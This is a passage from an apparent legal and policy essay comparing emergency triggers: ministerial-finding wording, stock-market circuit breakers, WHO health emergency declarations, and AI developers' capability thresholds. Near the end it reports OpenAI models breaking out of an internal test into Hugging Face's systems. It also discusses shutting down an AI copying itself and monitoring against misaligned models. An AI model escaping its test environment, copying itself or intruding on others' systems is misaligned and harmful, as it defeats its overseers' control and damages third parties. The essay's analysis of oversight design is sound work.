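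Under the first, a court can ask whether the system had escaped; under the second, whether the minister had good grounds for thinking so; and under the third, little more than whether the minister was honest. The UK amendment on data centres and AI models also makes the minister's belief part of the condition.

The first wording makes a shutdown unlawful if the evidence was strong but turned out to be wrong, which could make a minister hesitate when a shutdown is needed. The second avoids this and still requires grounds, so it is probably the best choice for an emergency. But *Liversidge* shows that judges under pressure can read the second as if it were the third, and Story read a condition that did not mention belief in a similar way. A drafter who uses the second wording should add that a court will decide whether the cause was reasonable.

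It also matters who can overturn the finding. The committee under Regulation 18B could hear a detainee's objections, but it could only advise the Home Secretary to release him. Legislatures sometimes try to make a finding final by barring the courts from reviewing it, but this does not always succeed. A British act of 1950 barred court challenges to the decisions of a commission that compensated people for property lost abroad. In the *Anisminic* case of 1968, as Neuberger explains, the House of Lords quashed a decision anyway, because the commission had made a legal error that took it outside its powers. Someone has to interpret such a clause, as with any other rule, and in that case the judges did. Parliament could have responded with clearer wording, the remedy Hoadly had in mind.

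Review also has to come soon enough to matter. The Illinois judge acted five days after the president called up the Guard. Liversidge had been detained for almost a year and a half when the Lords ruled, and Mott lost his case nine years after his court martial. If an AI system is copying itself to new computers, waiting for a court to approve a shutdown could take too long. A government can usually reverse a mistaken shutdown, with some loss to the company and its customers, but it may not be able to recover the copies. This favours letting the minister act first and requiring a court to rule within days.

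All three cases concern officials who found that an emergency existed, so they offer little help when a minister wrongly finds that a runaway system is not an emergency. No one has been detained and no system has been shut down, so it may be unclear who could sue. A legislature worried about inaction would have to give someone, perhaps a technical agency, the right to ask a court for a finding.

Finally, an official who applies a rule has more power if they can also change it. A cricket scorer cannot rewrite the scoring rule, but the British government had made Regulation 18B itself under a 1939 act, and Parliament could annul such regulations but not amend them. To regain the freedom that "if satisfied" had given it, the government could have restored those words and faced the objections in Parliament. Instead, the judges in *Liversidge* gave it much the same freedom without a vote.

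An American president restricted by the National Guard statute may be able to use another law instead. As Just Security notes, *Trump v. Illinois* did not rule out using the Insurrection Act, although the ruling's reasoning creates new obstacles to doing so. One section of that act applies whenever the president "considers" that unlawful obstruction or rebellion has made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. Similarly, a strict condition in a new AI law would restrain a minister very little if an older emergency law allowed the same shutdown whenever the minister thought it necessary. The drafter would need to amend the older law too, or state that ministers can shut down AI systems only under the new one.

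## Stock-market trading halts and WHO health emergencies

In the militia, detention and National Guard cases, an official had to find that the emergency condition held. When US share prices fall far enough in one day, trading stops without any such finding. By contrast, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) declares international health emergencies under a definition that contains no numbers. Both triggers have operated in real crises, so we can see how each kind can fail.

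### A fall of 7 percent

In the United States, a market-wide circuit breaker halts trading in all shares on every exchange when the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of about 500 large companies, falls by a set percentage. The New York Stock Exchange's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) lists thresholds of 7, 13 and 20 percent below the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 percent stops trading for 15 minutes, but has no effect if it comes after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day, whenever it happens. An earlier version of the rule, which the legal blog BrokeAndBroker quotes, uses the words "shall halt trading", so nobody at the exchange may decide to wait.

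The markets turn the percentages into index levels every day, as the Consolidated Tape Association's *SIP MWCB Overview* explains. If the index closed at C, the level for a fall of p is C × (1 − p). On Friday 6 March 2020 the S&P 500 closed at 2,972.37, so the levels for Monday were:

- 7 percent: 2,972.37 × 0.93 = 2,764.30
- 13 percent: 2,972.37 × 0.87 = 2,585.96
- 20 percent: 2,972.37 × 0.80 = 2,377.90

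On Monday, with the coronavirus spreading and oil prices collapsing, the index fell below 2,764.30 within five minutes of the opening, and trading stopped. According to the law firm Sidley, prices recovered slightly after the halt, then fell again and closed even lower. Much the same happened on 12 and 16 March, and on 18 March the halt came in the middle of the day. On 16 March the index closed down 12 percent, which was not enough to trigger the 13 percent halt. Before that month, the exchanges had halted trading across the market only once, in 1997.

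These four halts are the best counterexample to the application claim. Line 2 of the syllogism was "the S&P 500 has fallen 7 percent", which a computer calculated. Nobody had to judge whether the fall was serious or a pause would help. An official who thought the selling was justified could not have kept the market open.

People had judged beforehand that 7 percent was the right figure, but the application claim concerns finding that a case meets a condition, not choosing the condition. The claim seems false of 9 March, unless it means only that people could have recognised a malfunction, as Ruth can recognise that Tom has miscounted the dead. The relocation claim is even less plausible, since it is hard to name anybody who held a sovereign decision over the market that morning, and even the people who wrote the rule could not have changed it in five minutes.

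### Choosing and revising the number

Much of the judgement went into choosing the number, and the exchanges have had to revise it more than once. Bloomberg's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?* (2020) notes that a presidential commission led by Nicholas Brady first recommended circuit breakers in 1988, after the October 1987 crash. The first version would have stopped trading for an hour if the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 250 points, which was then about 12 percent. The exchanges later raised the limits, but the Dow rose faster. In October 1997 the market closed early after a fall of about 550 points, which was only about 7 percent, and many people in the markets thought the closure unnecessary.

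In 1998 the exchange changed its thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 percent of the Dow's average close in the previous month, converted into points once a quarter. The Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Adjusts Circuit Breaker* reports one such adjustment, from 900 points to 800. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow lost about 9 percent and recovered most of it within the hour without triggering a halt. According to the stock exchange IEX (2020), the consensus was that a halt would have been better. The exchanges then narrowed the thresholds and replaced the Dow with the S&P 500. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, approved the present percentages as a trial in 2012 and made them permanent in March 2022 (Federal Register, 2022).

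Even a well-chosen number can miss some cases. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2011), the halts are meant to let people notice and respond to a very fast fall, without preventing prices from settling at a new level. An index that loses 6 percent a day for five days ends nearly 27 percent down without a single halt. That probably fits the purpose, because traders have every night to think. A 7 percent fall pauses trading at 3:24 p.m. but not at 3:26, which is harder to explain, except that the market is about to close anyway.

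A further problem is how to compute the index when some of its shares have stopped trading. The exchanges can also halt a single share to calm the market, and its last price may then stay in the index while the rest of the market keeps falling. A notice in the Federal Register (2011) asked whether many such halts could leave the index out of date and so delay a market-wide halt.

Authorities can also halt trading at their own discretion. *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020), a client memo from Shearman & Sterling, describes these powers alongside the automatic halts. The SEC, for example, can suspend all trading on an exchange for up to 90 days unless the president disapproves. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the exchanges stayed shut for the rest of the week. No circuit breaker could have closed them, because trading had not opened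 and no index had fallen.

There is fairly good evidence that the 2020 halts helped. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that trading volume rose and buyers came back for the shares that had fallen hardest. The World Federation of Exchanges also found the halts effective, though it is the exchanges' industry group.

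### Wrong prices on 3 June 2024

A numerical trigger needs correct data, and someone has to notice when the data are wrong. One set of stock-market rules pauses trading in individual shares. Software calculates a band of permitted prices around each share's recent average, and if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The Consolidated Tape Association publishes the bands for shares listed in New York. On the morning of 3 June 2024, a new software release produced wrong bands, as The Stack (2024) reported, and trading paused in dozens of shares. Some trades in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, appeared at about $185 a share, 99.97 percent below the previous Friday's close, according to ThinkAdvisor's *NYSE Fixes Issue That Showed 99% Drops, Triggered Trading Halts* (2024).

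That evening the exchange announced that it would cancel all Berkshire trades at or below $603,718.30 (Fortune, 2024). The $185 price was obviously a mistake, but the cutoff was only about 4 percent below that day's closing price, so somebody had to judge which prices were errors.

People who had paid too much did not get their trades cancelled. When trading in Berkshire resumed, the price rose above $741,000, then fell by over $100,000 in a single step and closed at $631,110. Interactive Brokers (2024), a brokerage that had asked for the high-priced trades to be undone, told the SEC in a letter that the exchanges had decided they lacked the authority to review those trades because they had taken place within the published bands.

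On the same day, the exchange used its judgement to undo trades that were priced too low, while a rule stopped it from even considering trades that were priced too high. The rule is useful because it prevents an exchange from choosing which customers to rescue, but it also left some buyers with a loss of over $100,000 a share.

None of this involved the market-wide halt, but the index used to trigger it can fail too. A few days earlier, a glitch had left the S&P 500 without live prices for an hour, ThinkAdvisor reported. If shares had crashed during that hour, somebody might have had to decide, without the index that defines the fall, whether the market had fallen 7 percent.

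### Four days of circuit breakers in China

China's circuit breaker failed even though it measured the market correctly. From the start of 2016, a fall of 5 percent in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 percent stopped it for the rest of the day. The index passed both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour in total. That night the China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule, which had been in force for four trading days.

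The commission concluded that the halts had done more harm than good. Once trading resumed after the first halt, shareholders knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them selling until the next day, so many hurried to sell. Because the threshold was public and exact, they could race each other to sell before the market reached it. The first two American thresholds are six points apart, so the market can fall further after the first halt before triggering the second.

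The commission's power to suspend its own rule overnight partly supports the relocation claim, because a trigger does little to restrain a body that can withdraw it whenever it is met. But the commission did not claim that the index had fallen by less than 7 percent. It had to withdraw the rule publicly, a week after introducing it, and the government replaced its chairman the following month.

### Training compute as a threshold for AI

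The closest equivalent in AI law is a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks and take on extra duties such as safety testing and incident reporting. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10^26 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same figure for its reporting duty. These thresholds are weaker than the emergency triggers now under discussion, because crossing one brings more scrutiny but does not shut anything down.

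For the most common kind of language model, developers can estimate the figure with a short formula:

- operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

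Adding up the operations used to train a model is easy, but people still have to decide which ones to count. If a developer trains a model on text that another model wrote, the operations that produced the text could count or not. So could those used in a failed training run that informed the next one, or in fine-tuning after the main run. California counts later fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's guidance, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Each answer removes some doubtful cases, as Hart would expect, and a new training method can create others.

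The number is also only a loose measure of danger. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and less than a tenth of Llama's total. Yet it beat Llama 3.1 on most of the tests for which DeepSeek published results. As training becomes more efficient, a compute threshold set for one generation of models therefore covers less of what worries legislators. The old limits on the Dow had the opposite problem, because falls too small to matter came to trigger them.

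Training compute also excludes the operations a model uses while working on a task, and it doesn't measure what the model can reach once connected to tools or the internet. A large model that predicts only the weather might exceed the threshold without threatening anyone.

The AI Act deals with this by treating the threshold as a presumption of systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it, using criteria such as the model's capabilities and number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold. This flexibility probably fits the purpose better than a fixed limit, but it brings back much of the discretion that the threshold was supposed to remove.

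Compute thresholds have another weakness that trading halts do not share. An independent company calculates the S&P 500, and everyone can watch the index. Usually only the developer knows how much compute it has used, so it is the first to judge whether it has crossed the threshold. It can also plan a training run to end just below the threshold.

### The WHO's definition of an emergency

The formal name for what the WHO declares is a public health emergency of international concern. The definition in WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), a treaty, has three parts:

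1. The event is extraordinary.
2. It poses a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease.
3. It may require a coordinated international response.

The WHO's definition of a health emergency sets no minimum number of cases, deaths or countries, and the word "extraordinary" in it is very open to interpretation. People who write escalation criteria for AI incidents have nevertheless borrowed from these rules.

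The definition also contains the words "which is determined", so an outbreak is not legally such an emergency until somebody determines that it is. Whoever does so still has to apply the three parts of the definition, and others can use those parts to argue that the determination was wrong. The definition therefore differs from Hart's game of scorer's discretion, though the two may sound alike.

The regulations use more specific conditions at an earlier stage, when a government has to decide whether to tell the WHO about an outbreak. Governments must always report a single case of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. For other events, including any case of Ebola, they answer four questions:

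- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A country that answers "yes" to two of the questions must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The four named diseases work almost like a numerical threshold, because a laboratory can settle whether a patient has smallpox. The questions need judgement, but a mistaken "yes" does little harm, since it leads only to a report.

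The director-general then determines whether there is an emergency. Article 12, which the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces with its latest amendments, requires the director-general to consult the affected state. If the two do not agree within 48 hours, the director-general must follow a procedure in which an Emergency Committee of outside experts gives its views before the director-general makes the final determination. Until 2026, directors-general had always convened the committee before declaring an emergency.

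A declaration allows the director-general to issue temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers. They expire after three months unless renewed, and governments do not have to follow them. The director-general has wide discretion over whether an emergency exists but very little power over the response, whereas Schmitt's sovereign decided both. A declaration can still do harm, because governments often respond by closing borders and airlines by cancelling flights, whatever the WHO advises.

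### Ebola in 2018–2019 and mpox in 2022

An Ebola outbreak began in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018. The Emergency Committee met that October, and again in April and June 2019, and each time it advised against declaring an emergency. By the June meeting the virus had crossed into Uganda. The committee accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and might spread further, but found that it did not meet all three criteria. Its acting chair said a declaration would bring little benefit and might lead to travel and trade restrictions that would hurt the country.

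Health lawyers objected that the usefulness of a declaration is not part of the definition. They seem to be right. Whether an event may require a coordinated response depends on the event, not on how airlines and border officials are likely to behave. The committee's worry was sensible, but it should have been considered when deciding what to recommend. Instead, the committee let its concern about the response affect its finding on whether the condition was met, like a minister who finds that a trigger has not been met in order to avoid a harmful shutdown.

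The WHO's emergency committee on the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo changed its advice on 17 July 2019, three days after health officials confirmed a case in Goma, a city of more than a million people on the Rwandan border. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency the same day. By then there had been about 2,500 cases and more than 1,600 deaths.

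The director-general declared mpox an emergency without the committee's agreement. The disease had long circulated in parts of Africa, but in May 2022 it began to spread quickly in countries where it had been rare. The committee advised against a declaration in June and could not reach a consensus in July, when nine members were against and six in favour. The opponents pointed out that few people were dying and that most cases were among men who had sex with men, who might face more stigma if an emergency was declared. Tedros declared one on 23 July, by which time there had been more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries, and five deaths.

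Tedros acted within his powers, since the committee only advises. His decision is also easy to defend under the definition, because the disease had spread to 75 countries. But the nine members had not misread the definition either. They and Tedros largely agreed on the facts and disagreed about whether those facts were extraordinary enough to need an international response. Such a dispute can end only if someone has the authority to settle it, which makes mpox the clearest example in this field of a determiner choosing between defensible answers.

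A numerical condition would not obviously have done better. The Ebola outbreak would have met a condition based on deaths long before July 2019, but mpox probably would not have met it in 2022. If the condition had been based on the number of countries affected, mpox would have met it and the Ebola outbreak would not.

### The pandemic emergency and the Ebola declaration of 2026

During COVID-19, the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments acted only in March, after Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic. That word had no legal force in the regulations. States later added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", which took effect on 19 September 2025, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). To qualify, an international emergency must come from a communicable disease that:

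- has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so
- is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
- requires rapid international action that involves the whole of government and society

The longer definition is more specific but still has no numerical threshold. The repeated phrase "high risk" lets the director-general act on a forecast.

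The new level was first seriously tested in May 2026, when a rare species of Ebola called Bundibugyo spread in the eastern Congo. Tedros declared an international emergency on 17 May but found that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), he went through the definition part by part. The affected Congolese province had only eight confirmed cases, but it also had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected, and no approved vaccine or treatment existed. Two infected travellers had reached Uganda, so the virus had already spread internationally. The response needed international coordination to find out how far it had spread.

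Publishing reasons in this form lets others check them, which they could not have done if the WHO had said only that the director-general considered the outbreak extraordinary. The statement originally included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the capital, but the WHO removed it after a second test was negative. Readers could see that the determination did not depend on that case.

Tedros declared the emergency before convening the Emergency Committee. In a briefing on 20 May (WHO, 2026), he said that no director-general had done this before and that he had acted because of the urgency. He had consulted both countries' health ministers. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that the committee met on 19 May and agreed with both of his findings. This sequence resembles letting a minister shut down a runaway AI system first and face review within days, although the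 committee, unlike a court, could not have overturned the finding.

The early declaration did not contain the outbreak. By mid-August there were 5,021 confirmed cases and 2,378 deaths, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026), and Tedros admitted that the virus "had a big head start". He again determined that the outbreak was an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency, in line with the committee's advice in WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). A pandemic emergency depends on spread across several states, which a case count alone does not show, and the outbreak was still overwhelmingly in one.

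The virus later reached Kenya and Nigeria, though neither had reported new cases in the weeks before WHO's November update, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Tedros continued the emergency on 18 November. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reported more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths in the Congo by 24 November.

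Tedros was director-general in both 2019 and 2026, and applied the same three-part definition to Ebola in the same part of the Congo. He declared an emergency after about 2,500 cases in 2019 and after ten confirmed cases, two of them in Uganda, in 2026. There were good reasons to act faster in 2026. Health workers in 2018 had a vaccine that worked against the species they faced, and the Bundibugyo virus had crossed a border before anyone knew how far it had spread. But Ebola had also crossed a border in June 2019, and the committee still advised against a declaration. At least part of the difference probably came from how the people involved chose to read the definition.

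### Certainty and fit to purpose

With a numerical trigger, everyone can know the threshold in advance. Any trader could have worked out the halt level of 2,764.30 before the market opened on 9 March 2020, and nobody could accuse the exchange of stopping trading to protect a friend. But a numerical trigger applies even when the reason for it is absent, as in 1997, and doesn't cover an emergency that takes another form, as in September 2001. Officials can apply a standard according to its purpose in cases that nobody foresaw. They can also wait for months in one outbreak and act within days in another, and it is hard to show that either choice broke the rules.

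A drafter choosing between a numerical trigger and a judgement should consider how much harm a false alarm would do. Exchanges can use a crude number because a needless halt wastes only 15 minutes of trading. Declaring a health emergency needlessly can deprive a country of much of its trade and tourism, which is a reason for someone to assess the whole situation first. The health regulations already use both methods, since one case of smallpox requires a report but does not by itself create an international emergency.

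An AI law could likewise use fixed triggers for a short pause and require judgement for a longer one. If a system had caused ten deaths, or had ignored a stop command for ten minutes, the developer might automatically have to report the incident, keep the logs and pause the system for a day. A shutdown lasting months would require a finding, with published reasons, that a standard such as "loss of control" had been met. The one-day pause would still stop some harmless systems, and a hospital might need an exemption even from that. The triggers would work best if someone other than the developer supplied the data on deaths and ignored commands.

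Legislators would probably also want a discretionary power for emergencies that don't meet the numerical threshold. Officials might then use it whenever the threshold produced a result they disliked. The president provides a check on the SEC, which cannot use its own power to close an exchange if he disapproves. The WHO's check is weaker, because the Emergency Committee can only advise. But the director-general has to publish the committee's views along with the determination, so in July 2022 Tedros could not declare an emergency without disclosing that most of the committee had disagreed.

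## Capability thresholds applied by Anthropic and OpenAI

Unlike the director-general of the WHO, who applies a definition that governments wrote, an AI developer with a capability threshold writes the definition itself, tests its own model, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and carries out the response. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first thresholds in 2023 and have since applied them to many models, so their thresholds have the longest record of use of any AI triggers.

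Both companies follow roughly the same steps:

1. The company defines a dangerous capability in writing.
2. It tests new models for signs of that capability.
3. Its leaders determine whether a model has reached the threshold.
4. If it has, the company adds the safeguards it promised, or stops work until it can.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

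OpenAI sets pass marks for its automated tests in advance, but a model that reaches them has not necessarily crossed the threshold. OpenAI's decision on whether it has also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Reaching the pass marks therefore leads to a decision but does not determine its outcome, as with a case of smallpox under the health regulations.

A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they name, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and may decide without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outsiders take part only if OpenAI asks them to. The status of the team that assesses these risks is disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI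 had disbanded it in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team remained.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025 one of its thresholds was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model with that ability needed safeguards at the third level, ASL-3.

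Anthropic first applied ASL-3 that month, when it released Claude Opus 4, although it had not found that the model crossed the threshold. It wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and that it might relax them if it later found that the model did not. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began work on the safeguards anyway because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold.

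The safeguards included programs that monitor conversations and block help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls to stop anyone stealing the model. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's computers, because stealing the model would mean copying a very large file.

Anthropic's policy applied the higher level of safeguards to models that had reached a threshold and to models that the company had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" it. That wording seems to have made the safeguards compulsory for Opus 4, though Anthropic also described them as a precaution that its policy allowed.

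The difficulty was mainly one of fact, because the ideal test was as impossible here as it was for Karnofsky's tripwire. Nobody disputed what "significantly help" meant. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided such questions, and the board could have stepped in. California's SB 53 did not yet exist, so no state official could have held the company to its policy.

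### How much doubt is enough

Anthropic's approach reverses the usual burden of doubt. We can compare two ways of writing the same trigger:

- If the company finds that a model has the capability, it must add the safeguards.
- Unless the company can rule out that a model has the capability, it must add the safeguards.

The two versions give different results only when the evidence is unclear. Suppose tests leave a 20 percent chance that a model could help a novice make a weapon. The company has not found that the model has the capability, so the first version requires nothing. But the company can hardly claim to have ruled the capability out, so the second version requires safeguards.

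The second version has an advantage when the company does its own testing. Under the first, a company that tests carelessly finds less and so has to do less, whereas under the second, careless testing leaves more doubt and makes safeguards more likely. The company can also act early, without first having to announce that its product helps people make weapons.

Anthropic still has to decide how much doubt is enough to require the safeguards. Karnofsky accepted that some doubt will probably always remain, so if any doubt counted, almost every new model would need them. If a 20 percent chance is too high and one in a million is low enough, the company has to set a threshold somewhere in between, but Anthropic did not give a figure. It released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 but kept Sonnet 4 at the lower ASL-2, according to its safety document for both models. It also ruled out that Opus 4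 needed anything stricter than ASL-3. These findings may have been right, but the words "rule out" do not specify how much doubt is acceptable, so Anthropic had to judge that each time.

### A staff survey on automated research

Anthropic had another threshold for AI that could do AI research. At the start of 2026 this was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, scored so high on most of the company's automated tests for this ability that the company could no longer use them to distinguish a system able to replace a junior researcher from one that was just very good at tests.

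Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey. It asked 16 people whether three months of work on the surrounding tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. None thought so, and the company determined that the model had not crossed the threshold.

Later that month Anthropic replaced the threshold with a more demanding one, which covered AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. In April it surveyed 18 staff about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic did not discuss the question further with the respondents, but suspected that doing so would have lowered these numbers, as it had with Opus 4.6. It determined that Mythos Preview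 had not crossed the new threshold.

The threshold's wording was fairly clear, since a company that hires junior researchers knows what they do, but it was hard to judge whether an AI system had met it. A system may write code far faster than any new recruit and still be unable to manage a week-long project, and no test score can establish whether such a system counts as a replacement for a junior researcher.

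The February answers are fairly good evidence that the staff shared a judgement. But the sample was only 16 people, all of whom worked for the company. Follow-up conversations can also distort the result as well as correct misunderstandings, because the number of yeses can only fall if the company talks only to the people who answered yes.

Karnofsky, who argued for if-then commitments in 2024, helped design Anthropic's policy. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, he later wrote that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Outsiders cannot easily check whether he is right, because the main evidence was the opinion of people inside the company, and only Anthropic's leadership and board could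 directly overrule the finding.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice.

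OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes three kinds of test: hacking puzzles, a measure of how consistently the model breaks into web applications, and complete attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI considered success on all three necessary for High capability but not sufficient, so a model that passes them all may still be below High.

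The previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough to pass. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three and completed 12 of the 15 simulated attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. But in separate tests by the security company Irregular, it solved none of the realistic multi-stage scenarios. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out High capability, so it treated the model as High.

This was more systematic than simply stating doubt, because OpenAI had decided which results would leave the question open. People still had to choose the tests and pass marks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also left out the doubt when he called the model "our first model that hits 'high'" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

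The High rating led to an argument about which safeguards the framework required. The framework has a table covering High cyber models. The column listing safeguards requires them against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, for "large-scale internal deployment", and does not mention autonomy. But according to the column describing the risk, such a model could defeat OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", roughly the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction.

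The two sides read the table differently:

- The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had to have the misalignment safeguards in place for any High cyber model it used widely inside the company.
- OpenAI said that it needed them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and would make its intended meaning clearer in future versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

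OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguards, since a model that cannot act for long on its own is unlikely to escape or to sabotage research, and Fuller might have favoured it. But the framework already covers such models in an appendix, which lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. The Midas Project seems to have the better reading of the text, because OpenAI's reading removes the need to show this and so makes the appendix partly redundant.

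The difference mattered because OpenAI, by its own account, had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures and the judgement of its own experts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model before release and found that it was still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and accepted that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards.

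OpenAI treated doubt in opposite ways in the same document. It could not rule out High cyber capability, so it added safeguards against misuse. But it did not consider the misalignment safeguards compulsory, since it had no evidence of long-range autonomy, even though it probably could not have ruled that out either.

Most of the difficulty here came from the framework's wording, though OpenAI's reading also raised a question of fact. Hart wrote that "we" make our aim more definite when a new case arises, and here, unusually, the people who wrote the rule and those who applied it belonged to the same organisation. But OpenAI's account of its intentions isn't decisive, because it published the framework for others to rely on, and they had only the text to go by.

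SB 53 had made published frameworks binding in January, so by February California's attorney general could also dispute OpenAI's reading and investigate. Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny to Nolan that it was investigating. Gallagher, whose article presents the Midas Project's view, points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale. OpenAI's reading prevailed in practice, at least at first, but could still prove wrong.

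### Astra and the Critical threshold

The Critical threshold for cybersecurity is harder to reach. OpenAI's definition, which dates from April 2025, covers a model that can do either of two things:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention
- plan and carry out, from start to finish, "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when told only the general goal

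The framework does not define "hardened" or "novel". One difference between the two thresholds is that High refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and Critical to "hardened" ones.

Outsiders applied this definition before OpenAI announced any finding that a model might meet it. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several experts who thought the models had reached Critical. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought they had on "a plain reading", but wondered whether "all severity levels" required deeper access, such as control of a computer's operating system.

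His doubt applies only to the part of the definition about unknown flaws. A new kind of attack on a hardened target would meet the definition without such a flaw, but someone has to decide whether Hugging Face was hardened and whether the attack was new. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating and later said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. The critics knew the definition and the broad facts, but not the test results.

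Astra, a later model, had no part in that attack. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI gave more details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

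OpenAI's monitoring also has a "cannot rule out" rule. If the system signals a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to determine conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The time limit means staff cannot keep the model running simply by continuing to investigate.

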